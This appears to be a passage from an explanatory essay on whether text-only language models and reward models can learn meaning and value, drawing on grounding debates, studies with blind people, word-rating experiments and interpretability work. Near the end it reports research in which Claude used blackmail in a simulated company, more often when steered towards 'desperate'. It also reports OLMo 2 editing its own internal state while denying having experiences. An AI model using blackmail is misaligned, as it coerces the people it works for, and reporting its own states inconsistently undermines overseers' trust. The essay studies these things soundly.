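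Two more examples support the claim that form is not enough. A model that has processed all the Java code on GitHub, but never the output of any program, can't learn what running a program does. A model that has learned from English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs can't count the jumping dogs in a picture. Bender and Koller admit that these tests are unfair, and say that this is their point, because the training data lacks what the tests require.

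Their conclusion is narrower than the story suggests, because it covers only systems that learn just to predict text. They accept that such systems pick up a useful "reflection" of meaning, and that a learner could get some meaning from extra signals, such as records of whether a conversation succeeded. Preference data look like a signal of this kind, since each mark made by a person records how they reacted to a text. The argument therefore applies fully to a base model but only partly to a reward model built from it. It applies more fully when fewer of the marks came from people, and for several of the ten reward models few did.

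### Would the octopus fail?

The prediction of failure is the part of the octopus argument that has held up worst. In 2019, Bender and Koller prompted OpenAI's language model GPT-2 with the bear emergency, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" By 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière had pointed out that language models often gave plausible answers to questions such as how to build a coconut catapult.

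Bender and Koller anticipated the reply that more text would solve the problem. They argued that people constantly say new things about a changing world, so an octopus with no grasp of meaning would have to memorise infinitely many answers. But a system can answer a new question without having memorised the answer if it has learned how the things in the question usually relate. The islanders' chat was also an unusually limited source. They had presumably never discussed bears, whereas a language model's training text includes survival manuals and accounts by people chased by bears.

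Even if this objection is right, the octopus could not pick out a coconut placed in front of it beside a mango and a coil of rope. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, defend text-only models but accept that the octopus lacks this part of the concept. But recognising a thing and valuing it are different abilities. Many people couldn't pick platinum out of a tray of grey metals, yet they know it is worth more than tin. Similarly, a reward model that compares "breathing" with "love" doesn't have to recognise an instance of either.

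### Meaning without a link to things

Piantadosi and Hill dispute the premise that meaning is a link to something outside language. Many terms have meaning but refer to nothing. People can reason about a perpetual motion machine, which is impossible, or a king of San Francisco, although the city has none. Even for ordinary objects, the things a word refers to seem to matter less than one might expect. A country could issue postage stamps made of glass or larger than a house, and anyone who knows what stamps are for would recognise them as stamps.

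On their account, the meaning of "postage stamp" lies mostly in its relations to other concepts, such as paying, letters and delivery. Philosophers call this conceptual role. For example, the equation force = mass × acceleration specifies how its three terms depend on one another without defining any of them separately, and most people who use it could say little more about what force is.

Text can reveal such relations because people's concepts shaped the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produced them. They count reference as one optional part of a concept's role, alongside others such as colour and valence (how good or bad something seems). If they are right, a model could learn the valence of "breathing" the same way it learns the purpose of stamps, provided that people's writing reflects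 that valence.

Bender and Koller reject any account on which meaning consists of relations among expressions, because people use language to communicate about their world. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that many different networks of concepts are equally coherent, so something besides the relations must determine which network is about our world. For example, the hues of a colour wheel form a circle, but so do the hours on a clock. A learner who knew only that twelve items formed a circle could not tell whether they were hues or hours.

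A version of this problem applies to value. Suppose a learner knew that "joy" and "bliss" belong at one end of a scale and "agony" and "grief" at the other, but not which end was good. It might not be able to tell from how the words for feelings relate to each other, but it probably could from how they relate to words for actions, because writers describe people seeking joy and fleeing agony. Preference data can also help, since a rater who chooses the kinder of two answers gives the model a clue that does not depend on knowing what the words mean.

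### Reference through other people's words

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that reference matters but dispute the premise that training on text gives a model only form. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still talk about it, because their use of the term goes back, through teachers and newspapers, to physicists who have handled it. Similarly, a language model learns from text shaped by people who dealt with the things they described.

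A causal chain is not enough for reference, since fire causes smoke but smoke is not about fire. Coelho Mollo and Millière add, in a 2026 summary of their argument, that an internal state refers to a thing only if evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carries information about that thing. Training on human feedback can do this when developers reward accurate answers, because it then favours internal states that track the facts, and a state that doesn't match the facts counts as a mistake.

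More tentatively, they suggest that predicting text can sometimes be enough. A model that learns only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop internal states that track the position of the pieces, because the position determines which moves are legal. Predicting stories may teach a model about value in a similar way. What a character does next depends on what she wants, so a model that predicts stories well has to keep some track of what people want. If a diver's air runs out, for example, the likely continuations all depend on the fact that people will do almost anything to breathe.

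On their account, a reward model's scores could really be about people's preferences, because training selects the model's internal states for carrying information about which answers raters prefer. But the scores would mostly be about preferences among answers to requests for help, not about whether people prefer gravity to love.

Someone who sides with Harnad can object that the person in the uranium example, who learns about uranium from a newspaper, has held other metals and felt their weight, and so can connect the new word to words already grounded in experience. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede in their summary that a language model depends completely on other people's contact with the world, and that this is a substantial difference. In a comment below the summary, Wolfgang Stegemann objects that a thermometer also correlates with temperature without understanding it. But Coelho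 Mollo and Millière claim only that a model's internal states can be about things, and explicitly don't claim that the model understands anything. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees with them that reference is the kind of grounding at issue but considers the problem unsolved.

Coelho Mollo and Millière answer the octopus argument with a thought experiment. Implants record everything people perceive and do from birth, and a network learns to predict the next few seconds of millions of these recordings. The network would have links between words, sights and movements as rich as anyone could want. Yet, like a language model, it would have learned from records of other people's contact with the world. They conclude that text contains less information about the world than such recordings do, but still some.

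That gives researchers something to measure in the dispute. No amount of writing could convey the worth of breathing if the octopus's predicament were absolute, but if it is a matter of degree, text may convey the worth of some things well and others badly.

### Thinking without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) asks whether a mind needs senses at all. He imagines a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything, including its own body. In the eleventh century, Avicenna described a similar being, a man created floating in the air with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, who would still be aware that he existed.

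Chalmers sees no obstacle to a pure thinker proving that there are infinitely many prime numbers, or thinking "I think, therefore I am", unless thinking turns out to have a hidden nature that involves the body. He reviews several theories that suggest it does, and for each he finds good evidence that some thinking depends on the body or the senses, but not that all thinking does. He describes his case as a brisk overview rather than a decisive argument, and he does not claim that language models think.

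He then gives the pure thinker language. It could come to think about Barack Obama or water by receiving sentences about them, since the words connect it to both through the people who use them. But it would only partly grasp some concepts, such as "red", "painful" and "loud". It would resemble Mary, the colour scientist in a thought experiment, who knows all about red but has never seen it.

For valuation, "painful" matters more on that list than "red". People can value most things without caring about their colour, but they value many things, including breathing, because going without them is miserable. Chalmers's defence of text-only thought therefore leaves open the gap that the text-only explanation requires. The gap may not affect rankings, since a person who has never had a kidney stone can correctly rank it as worse than a stubbed toe based on what patients say. However, that person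 has felt other pains, unlike a text-only model.

Researchers still disagree about the argument. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of people who work on language technology, in which about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. It also reports computer scientist Ellie Pavlick's view that thought experiments alone can't decide the question, and that researchers should examine whether models' internal representations have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide.

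### What people born blind know about appearance

Researchers can study a milder version of the octopus's situation in people born blind, who have never seen a colour. Whatever they know about colours must come from what other people say or from reasoning. If words were useless without the matching sense, people born blind should know almost nothing about colours.

The review *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* reports that the conceptual knowledge of people born blind strongly resembles that of sighted people, even for objects and events that people usually learn about by looking. Sighted people also tend to judge red to be heavier than yellow, though few of them could explain why. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) reports that people blind from an early age made the same judgment, but less strongly. Language seems able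 to pass on even such a subtle association, with some loss.

The experiments also show where blind people's knowledge differs from that of sighted people. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes two in which Connolly and colleagues asked blind participants to name the colours of fruits and vegetables and to sort the same foods into groups. All but a few were highly accurate at naming the colours, but they did not use colour when sorting. Knowing that bananas and lemons are both yellow did not affect how similar they judged the two fruits to be.

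Kim, Elli and Bedny had blind and sighted people judge animals by size, height, shape, texture and colour. The two groups' answers were similar overall but differed notably in the details. Both groups said that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group judged bears to be larger than cows. Writers often mention the size of elephants but rarely have reason to compare a bear with a cow, so language probably conveys the large difference better than the small one.

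The bear example also shows the danger of treating the majority's answer as the truth. A dairy cow usually weighs more than a brown bear. The sighted participants may have been thinking of height, or of pictures of bears standing on their hind legs. Either way, their experience gave them an impression that the animals' weights don't support. The same caution applies to the crowd's ranking on EloEverything.

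The fruit experiment is more helpful to the text-only explanation because it separates knowing a fact from giving it weight. A reward model's base model has surely processed the statement that people die without air, just as the blind participants had heard that lemons are yellow. The explanation could hold that a model learns such facts from text without learning to give them weight in its judgments. But the low weight that blind people give to colour isn't obviously a defect, since someone who has to find a lemon by touch and smell has no use for its colour.

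### Why blindness is an imperfect model

People born blind still have their other senses, which a text-only model lacks. They can learn the shape of a lemon by holding it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* aimed to measure this kind of substitution by having early-blind and sighted people rate words for their associations with six kinds of sensation, including touch and internal bodily feelings. Its title indicates that touch partly makes up for the lack of sight.

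In Harnad's terms, blind people have a large grounded base. They can understand "red is a warm colour" through the warmth they have felt. They also learned language from people who responded to them. Bender and Koller stress that children in general learn words by attending to the same thing as a parent and do not pick up a language from television. A blind child can ask what a word means and hold out an object to learn its name.

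These advantages suggest that text-only models should do worse than blind people, but the models have the advantage of learning from far more language. Llama 3, the base of six of the ten reward models, learned from more than 15 trillion tokens. A person who heard 20,000 words a day would need over a million years to hear that much. That text may well include a comparison of a bear with a cow that no blind participant happened to hear.

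The analogy with blind people is weaker still for valuation. Blind people feel pain, hunger and relief, and have the same stake in breathing as everyone else, so their knowledge of colour cannot show what happens to values in a mind without feeling. No human group could show this. Chalmers knows of no person who has lacked every sense, including bodily ones, from birth, and thinks it very likely that such a person would never develop the ability to think. The closest thing to a test is to look at what models have learned from text.

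### How much of the senses text contains

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe early evidence from studies of colour words in 2021 and 2022. The layout of these words inside text-only models resembled the layout of the colours themselves, with "red" nearer to "orange" than to "green". After a few examples pairing colour words with the numerical codes computers use for colours, GPT-3 could produce reasonable codes for other colour words.

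Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, tested a much wider range of concepts. They used base models trained only to predict text, chiefly a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They reversed Harnad's dictionary by giving the model a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and having it supply the word. After one example of the format, the model gave the right word for about 80% of descriptions of everyday objects, and after 24 examples for about 89%. They recorded the vector the model formed just before answering and treated it as the model's concept of the object.

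The comparison with people's concepts used an existing collection of judgments in which people had looked at pictures of three objects, for instance an animal, a tool and a piece of fruit, and picked the odd one out. For each set, the model's choice was the object left over after pairing the two with the most similar vectors. It matched the individual person's choice 52.4% of the time. Guessing would give 33.3%, and even an ideal predictor would reach only about 67.7%, because people disagree with one another. The model, which had never processed a picture, therefore achieved about 56% of the possible improvement over guessing. An older type of word vector achieved about 30%.

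The match was closer when the task named a particular quality. Xu and colleagues used the vectors to place things on 52 scales, such as the size, speed or danger of animals. Each scale was a line between two extremes, such as "ant" and "whale" for size. The typical correlation with people's average ratings was 0.82, where 1 would be perfect. A model can evidently learn from text a good idea of which animals are dangerous, and people's attitudes to a shark depend more on how dangerous it is than on its exact colour.

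The largest shortfall was in colour, followed by texture and shape. Xu and colleagues note the parallel with people born blind and suggest that language may convey such properties inefficiently or not at all. The fruit experiment raises a third possibility. The training text contains many statements that fire engines and strawberries are red, so the model may have the information, but it may have little effect on which things the vectors place close together. The people in the study looked at pictures, which would draw more attention to colour than a written description does.

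Whichever explanation is right, this pattern of loss could inform the text-only explanation. The missing properties were those that people can see at a glance but that definitions seldom mention. Breathing and gravity have no colour or texture. They matter because of what depends on them, and text is best at conveying relations of that kind.

Xu and colleagues studied objects that people can see. In *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026) had 378 native Mandarin speakers rate words, including abstract ones. For the main set of ratings, people scored from 0 to 5 how strongly they experienced each word through six senses, including sensation inside the body, and through movements of five body parts. Internal sensation was rated strongest for 39% of the words, and only vision was rated strongest for more.

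The team then tried to predict these ratings from text. Many current language models have also learned from images, and some may have been trained on published ratings, so Chen and colleagues used simpler, ready-made word vectors computed from Chinese web pages and news, with one fixed vector for each word. For each of the eleven scales, they fitted a formula that converts a vector into a rating, using nine tenths of the 2,859 words that had vectors. They applied the formula to the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every word had a prediction from a formula fitted without its rating.

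The predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.62 on average, ranging from 0.78 for vision to 0.39 for taste. The formula tended to underestimate strong sensations. For "breakfast", people rated taste at 4.5 and the formula predicted 3.0. For a word meaning "longing", people rated internal sensation at 4.2 and the formula predicted 3.6. It still correctly ranked taste near the top for "breakfast" and internal sensation at the top for the word meaning "longing".

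A simple formula based on patterns in web pages matched the new ratings about as well as another group of Chinese speakers did. The formula's correlation with the ratings was 0.62. When Chen and colleagues compared their ratings with those of an earlier Chinese study for the words that both covered, the average correlation was also 0.62. The two comparisons used different sets of words, so they are not strictly equivalent.

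More than 80% of the words scored below 1 for taste, because most named things people rarely taste, such as staircases and treaties. Ranking hundreds of such words correctly is mostly a matter of chance. Chen and colleagues attribute the low figure for taste partly to this and partly to the difficulty of putting tastes and smells into words.

The formula depended on people's ratings, as well as text, to establish which patterns of word use go with which sensation. In each round, people had in effect grounded about 2,570 words, and the patterns in text extended that grounding to about 290 others. This is close to Harnad's proposal, in which some words are grounded directly and the rest through their relations to other words. The result shows that text contains much of the information about which words go with which sensations, but that a learner needs some help from outside the text to extract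 it.

Reward models get such help from preference data, though less directly, because raters judge answers, not the things the answers describe. The Chinese ratings are also limited as evidence about value. They record how strongly people sense a thing, not whether they like it, so a good breakfast and a spoonful of cough syrup could get the same score for taste.

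## What models report about the feel of words

The formula that Chen and colleagues fitted to Mandarin word vectors recovered a good deal about sensation from text, but fitting it required people's ratings. Researchers have no such formula for a chatbot, but they can ask it the questions they would ask a person, such as how strongly people experience "lemon" by tasting. The answers should be interpreted carefully as evidence of what text can teach, because a chatbot may answer badly about something its training text covered thoroughly. It may also answer well about something it rarely mentions unprompted.

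### Four models rate 4,442 words

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared four models' ratings of words with people's. (This is a different team from the one that had Llama 3 supply words for descriptions.) The human ratings came from two existing collections, which share 4,442 words. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on scales such as valence, size, and how exciting or calming a word is. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated words on the same 11 sensory and motor scales as in the Mandarin study. The team used 18 scales from the two collections: seven non-sensory, six sensory and five motor.

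GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 were trained on text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images. Each model rated the words four times, following almost the same instructions as the human raters. The team had to change one phrase, asking how strongly "human beings" experience a word, because the model kept replying that it had no body when asked about its own experience. The models were therefore predicting human answers, which reward models are also trained to do.

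To judge the predictions, Xu and colleagues measured how closely pairs of people agreed on each scale, and how closely each model agreed with individual people. They counted a match unless they found good evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

| Scales on which the model matched people | GPT-3.5 (text) | PaLM 2 (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) | Gemini (text and images) | Total |
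|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory (7) | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory (6) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 of 24 |
| Motor (5) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 of 20 |

The decline from the top row to the bottom is steep, and the test probably understates it. The team had 22,730 pairs of people for each non-sensory scale, but only 105 for each sensory scale and 196 for each motor one. More pairs make it easier to detect when a model falls slightly short, so the test was stricter on the non-sensory scales, where the models did better.

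However, matching people is easier than it sounds, because a model's ratings tend to resemble the average of many people's, and an average usually agrees with any one person better than another person does. On valence, for example, all four models agreed with individual people more closely than people agreed with each other. The models had the same advantage of resembling an average on the sensory scales, but three of the four matched people on none of them.

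Xu and colleagues also looked at how words relate to one another when several scales are combined. People's sensory ratings put "pasta" closer to "noodles" than to "roses", even though pasta and roses both have a smell. On this measure, the two OpenAI models resembled people almost as much for the sensory scales as for the non-sensory ones, with a difference of 0.13 standard deviations, but for the motor scales the difference was 1.87. The team suggest this is because writers seldom describe the movements of ordinary actions, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body than knowledge of colour does.

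### Good and bad without the sensations

Valence is the most important of the 18 scales for a reward model because it records how good or bad people consider whatever a word stands for. GPT-3.5's valence ratings correlated with people's at 0.90. Xu and colleagues also compared the Glasgow valence ratings with those other people had given in an earlier study, and found a correlation of 0.93. A model that had learned from text alone therefore predicted one group's ratings of good and bad nearly as well as a second group's ratings did.

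PaLM 2 did less well, at 0.78. Against the earlier ratings, its correlation dropped to 0.44, while GPT-3.5's was 0.83. PaLM 2 also failed to return ratings for several lists of words, so it may have had trouble with the task itself. One successful model is enough to show that text can carry valence. GPT-3.5 is an imperfect example, because OpenAI had also trained it on human feedback, which could have added something about what people like. It might also have memorised some of the human ratings, which were on the internet before OpenAI trained it. But the sensory ratings were just as public, and GPT-3.5 predicted those poorly.

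GPT-3.5 matched people much less well on internal bodily sensations than on valence. If the results follow bell curves, then about 90% of the time, two random people agreed more closely about internal sensations than a random person did with GPT-3.5. For valence, the figure was 33%, where 50% would mean no difference. PaLM 2 was even further from people on internal sensations. GPT-4 came close to matching people, at 53%, so a system without a body can predict which words people associate with internal sensations. It is less clear whether it could have done so from text alone, because GPT-4 also learned from images.

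These results weaken the text-only explanation. People may call a thing good because of sensations they have had, but a model can apparently learn that judgment from text, which is what a reward model needs, without being able to report much about the sensations. The explanation could still be right about things whose importance isn't obvious from how pleasant they are. Valence ratings measure how good or bad a thing seems, not how much depends on it, and somebody could find "gravity" neither pleasant nor unpleasant and still rank it as more important than nearly everything else.

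### Did the images help?

GPT-4's ratings were closer to people's than GPT-3.5's were on most scales, and Xu and colleagues investigated whether its training on images was the reason. They first correlated people's ratings on each scale with their ratings for vision, and found a correlation of 0.69 for how easily people can picture a word and 0.01 for taste. They then calculated how much GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.5 on each scale. If images had helped, the scales most correlated with vision should have improved the most.

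The models improved more on scales closer to vision. This closeness accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 (R² = 0.70) and about 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM 2 (R² = 0.26). An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), gives some of the underlying figures. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.27 to 0.76 for vision and from 0.26 to 0.91 for how easy a word is to picture, but only from 0.38 to 0.58 for foot and leg movements. When the team replaced vision with other scales in the calculation, the pattern grew weaker the less a scale had to do with seeing.

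Even so, this method cannot isolate the effect of images, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. OpenAI and Google changed much else between models and published few details. GPT-3.5 also had more room to improve on vision than on valence, where it was already close to the limit. In addition, the measure of closeness to vision ignores whether a relationship is positive or negative. It ranks internal sensation as one of the more visual scales, ahead of hearing and smell, but in the Mandarin ratings, words that people felt strongly inside the body tended to score slightly lower for vision. Photographs also cannot show what an internal sensation such as a stomach ache feels like. On the internal sensation scale, Gemini's ratings were further from people's than PaLM 2's were, even though Gemini had learned from images and PaLM 2 had not.

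Results from other models make it doubtful that training on images is necessary or sufficient. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, which works only with text, performed about as well as GPT-4. Conde, González and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, tested eight models, including three trained on images, on the same sets of ratings. Those three were no better than the others at rating how strongly people experience words through sight. A cleaner test would compare pairs of models that differ only in whether they were trained on images, as *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026) does with data from people reading.

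### Teaching a model to answer the question

One of Conde and colleagues' examples suggests that a model can rate words poorly even when it has the relevant information. People gave "lemon" 4.45 out of 5 for taste. GPT-4o gave it 4.49, but a nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, the family behind four of the ten reward models, gave it 0.01. Gemma 2's training text very likely included the fact that lemons have a taste, so the model probably failed to turn what it had learned into a rating. Similarly, GPT-3.5's ratings correlated with people's at 0.71 for how concrete a word is but at only 0.26 for how easy it is to picture, although the two questions have a lot in common.

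Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tried to correct such failures with a little extra training. They trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on people's ratings of 2,358 English words on the 11 Lancaster scales, then tested it on 1,572 other words. Before this training, its ratings for vision had almost no correlation with people's (-0.08), although it had learned from images. Afterwards, the correlation was above 0.8 on seven of the 11 scales. For touch, for example, it rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Taste improved least, from 0.36 to 0.56, probably because most words score close to zero for taste, as they did in the Mandarin ratings.

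A person's rating of "hammer" contains no information about velvet, so when the model rated "velvet" well after training on words such as "hammer", it must have used information it already had. The training seems to have taught it how to report that information. Some of the information may have come from pictures, since this was not a text-only model. But *Words that make SENSE* (Gupta, Mintz and Thomason, 2026) reports a comparable result using word vectors that older programs had computed from text alone. A small network was trained to convert the vectors of English words into Lancaster ratings. On words left out of training, its average squared error was about 40% lower than if it had given every word the average rating. It beat that baseline on all 11 scales, including internal sensation.

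Gupta and colleagues then used their network to rate nonsense words such as "caeduseousness", and asked 281 students which words went best with each sense. The students' choices agreed with the network most closely for internal sensation, with a correlation of 0.73. The students had no experience of caeduseousness to draw on, so they were presumably going by the word's resemblance to real ones, many of which name states of mind and end in "-ness" or "-tion". Some of what people report about the feel of words may therefore come from language rather than from their bodies.

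Wu and colleagues also found that training the model on Dutch ratings improved its ratings of English words, and vice versa. Training it on multiple-choice questions about the senses instead helped much less, and its ratings were no better than before on five of the 11 scales. What a reward model learns from preference data, which consists of judgments of answers, might transfer just as badly to questions about what things are worth. But the team used only about 800 multiple-choice questions, compared with nearly 26,000 English ratings, which could explain much of the failure.

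### When nobody asks about feelings

All of these tests named the sense or feeling they were about. Models behave differently in conversation, where they have to infer what is relevant. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) repeated two psychology experiments with 21 assistants, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In one experiment, researchers asked models to list four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. The instructions gave "sympathy" as an example, with the answers "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun". The researchers sorted answers by type, and these four show how: "hug" is something people sense or do, "friends" is social, "joy" is an internal state, and "sun" is a word association. For each noun, they calculated the share of answers in each category. They then checked whether the nouns that drew more answers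 about feelings from people also drew more from the models, and did the same for the other categories.

The three leading models gave far more word associations than people did and far fewer feelings and internal states, and the rest showed the same pattern. Average agreement with people across the four categories never exceeded about 0.37, while the researchers estimate that two groups of people would agree at 0.97. Larger models did no better, and Gemma 3 did worse with 27 billion parameters than with four billion. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, an older model that learned from text alone, came closest to people.

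The original participants answered in German, which could explain some of the mismatch. But the other experiment was in English and gave much the same result. In that experiment, the models had to give five clues to help a partner guess a word. For 236 abstract words, the best model's agreement with people was 0.36, compared with 0.91 between two groups of people.

Another language model sorted the answers, and in the first experiment it agreed with a human expert on 67% of them. Two people who sorted answers in the original German study agreed on 77%. This gap seems not to have mattered much, since the average agreement with people changed by only 0.014 when Chlapanis and colleagues sorted three models' answers by hand.

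The comparison with 0.91 is harsher than it looks, because that figure describes two groups of about 30 people each. A group's average is far more stable than one person's list. The researchers used a standard formula that connects the two:

R = N × r/(1 + (N - 1) × r)

R is the agreement between two groups of N people, and r is the agreement between two individuals. If R is 0.91 and N is 30, then r is about 0.25. One person's clues would agree with a group's at about √(0.25 × 0.91), or 0.48. The best model scored 0.36, which is much closer to an ordinary person's 0.48 than to a group's 0.91. It scored below an ordinary person even though the researchers averaged its answers over ten attempts. The average of ten attempts by one person would probably score higher than 0.48.

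The models also agreed with each other much more than with people. Chlapanis and colleagues attribute this shared pattern to training on text prediction, which rewards a model for learning which words go together. They doubt that larger models or better text would remove it. The training that turns a model into an assistant is another possible cause. All 21 models were assistants, and developers often teach assistants to deny having feelings, which might make them less likely to use words for feelings in other answers too. Running the same experiments on base models would help separate these explanations.

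### The same models, asked directly

Chlapanis and colleagues then asked the 21 models to rate how strongly they related each of 751 nouns to 14 qualities, such as colour, emotion, morality and time. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76 on average. The paper gives the human ceiling as about 0.89 in its main text but as 0.78 in an appendix, so the best models were either fairly close to people or practically level with them.

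These ratings also update the earlier findings about the senses, which Xu and colleagues based on models from 2023 and early 2024. On the five sensory scales in the newer study, the leading models of 2026 reached correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Most of them had learned from images, but Qwen3 with eight billion parameters, which had not, reached 0.81. A version of the same size that takes images reached only 0.30. Small models often failed completely on the sensory scales. Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters scored -0.16 on them, but 0.74 on the scales for emotion and other internal states, close to the best models. Internal sensation was not among the 14 scales, so the study doesn't show whether models now predict that better too.

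The researchers next looked for this information inside two small versions of Gemma 3. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. They collected 426 nouns that other studies had rated as strongly sensory, emotional, social or abstract. For each noun, they had ten riddle-like sentences written that ended with it, such as a description of a birthday party that ends in "surprise". They removed the last word and recorded which features were active just as the model was about to supply it. Features that responded to at least five nouns from one group became candidates.

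Finally, they measured how active each candidate feature was while the model was preparing to list properties of the 751 nouns, and compared this with people's ratings. For most scales, the best feature's activity correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. Picking the best of thousands of features inflates these figures, but with 751 nouns, luck alone would rarely produce a correlation above about 0.15. Some features tracked people's ratings better than the model's own answers did. The smaller Gemma's sensory ratings were almost uncorrelated with people's, at -0.09, while one of its features correlated with them at 0.58.

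That feature responds mainly to food, so it may track a topic that people find rich in sensation rather than sensation in general. Another feature, which the researchers list as a match for time, responds to advantages and setbacks. Chlapanis and colleagues acknowledge that the features are rough guides.

To check that the features affect what the model writes, the researchers repeated the listing experiment while holding one feature at a time at a high level. Turning up the feature for internal states raised the share of answers about feelings and other internal states by 9.4 percentage points. The social feature raised the share of social answers by 14.7 points, and the sensory feature raised the share of sensory answers by 5.3. These increases show that the model could produce such answers and had relevant information available while listing properties, although it usually wrote something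 else. Forcing a feature to stay active doesn't make a model resemble people, because people mention feelings for some words and not for others.

### Why "love" can still come first

This seems at first to conflict with how reward models behave. If language models neglect feelings, one might expect "love" and "bliss" to rank low, but reward models rank emotion words highest.

The two findings are about different abilities. To score "love" highly, a reward model only needs to have learned that people consider love good and that "love" is a common answer, and text conveys both. The listing experiments measured whether a model connects the meaning of other words to feelings. Given "justice", for example, a person might think of the anger of being cheated, while a model might list "law" and "court". A lawyer could also list "law" and "court" and still believe that love is all that matters.

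This difference suggests how a model could know a fact without giving it weight, as people born blind do with the colours of fruit. "Bliss" is good by definition, but people may see why breathing is good only when they recall a feeling. A model that rarely uses what it knows about feelings unless asked might judge "breathing" by its verbal associations, such as lungs and yoga, and score it too low.

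The idea is plausible, but it may have little to explain, because the reward models already ranked "breathing" higher than imperfect agreement with the crowd would predict. The listing experiments also tested assistants on abstract words, rather than reward models on words like "breathing". A direct test would have reward models score "breathing" twice, once with the usual question and once with a question that first mentions how it feels to go without air. If the score rose by more than it did for words such as "electronics", that would suggest the models had failed to use what they had learned.

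### Emotion inside the models

In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, also reported features for emotions in a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found 171 internal representations of emotion concepts, such as curiosity and frustration, which followed the emotional tone of a conversation and affected what Claude did. In a simulated company, Claude used blackmail in 22% of runs. The figure rose to 72% when the researchers strengthened the representation of "desperate" and weakened that of "calm", and fell to zero when they did the opposite. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) describes and criticises this work.

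The Anthropic team concluded that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning states that influence its behaviour somewhat as emotions influence people's. They did not claim that Claude feels anything. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think that even the claim of functional emotions goes too far. In people, they argue, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and it looks different in the brain from one occasion to the next. A fixed internal pattern for "fear" seems to them more like a learned concept than an emotion. They would accept that a model had emotions, even without a body or conscious feeling, if its internal states changed how it processed information for a sustained period, and not just which words it was likely to produce next.

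Whether the representations are emotions or only concepts of emotions matters less for the question of what text can teach, because a model can evidently learn them and act on them without a body. Other work has found similar structure. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) used more than 211,000 labelled texts to derive directions inside a model for different emotions. The directions formed a circle, ordered by how pleasant and how intense each emotion is, as in a well-known psychological model of human emotion. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers shifted a model's internal activity from anger towards joy or from joy towards anger, and three raters who did not know which change had been made all recognised the intended shift. The model's writing stayed fluent when shifted towards joy but became garbled swearing when shifted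 towards anger.

The most relevant experiment for reward models tested whether a model's choices depend on its internal representation of good and bad. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, first measured how a model's internal activity differed between passages about good states, such as relief, and bad ones, such as dread. They then had the model write about two meaningless places, with names such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". Next, they had it process the same text again and added the good or bad pattern to its activity during the passages about one of the zones. They then switched the pattern off and asked the model which zone it would like to continue in.

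The text was identical in every condition, so it gave no reason to prefer either zone. Five of the seven models still leaned towards a zone that Berg and Kaiser had paired with the good pattern and away from one paired with the bad pattern. This preference increased with the strength of the pattern.

They also repeated an earlier version of the experiment on OLMo 2, a text-only model whose developers have published copies from each stage of its training. The base model already had the pattern for good and bad, and it hardly changed afterwards. But the base model's choices barely depended on it. The effect was still small after training on example answers, and became strong only after training on preference data. The base model's preferences may have been weak partly because it hadn't been trained to answer questions. But the version trained on example answers could answer questions, and its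 preferences were still weak.

This suggests that a model learns from text to distinguish good from bad, and from preference data to choose the good. OLMo's developers trained the model directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model, but reward models learn from the same kind of pairs. If their scores depend on the same internal pattern, then words that activate it strongly, such as "love" and "bliss", should score highest. That would also fit the finding that one audited reward model gave extra points for a positive tone. Nobody has yet looked for the pattern in the ten reward models, so this is a guess.

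None of these experiments shows that a model feels anything. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) separates what an emotion feels like from what it does, and evidence about one does not settle the other. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) says that current models probably have the structure of emotions without the feeling, perhaps because they have picked up patterns in their training data. Berg and Kaiser leave the question open. When they gave OLMo 2 a tool for removing patterns they had added to its activity, it removed the full-strength bad pattern on about 35% of turns and random patterns on about 7%. In one conversation it used the tool while saying that it had no personal experiences.

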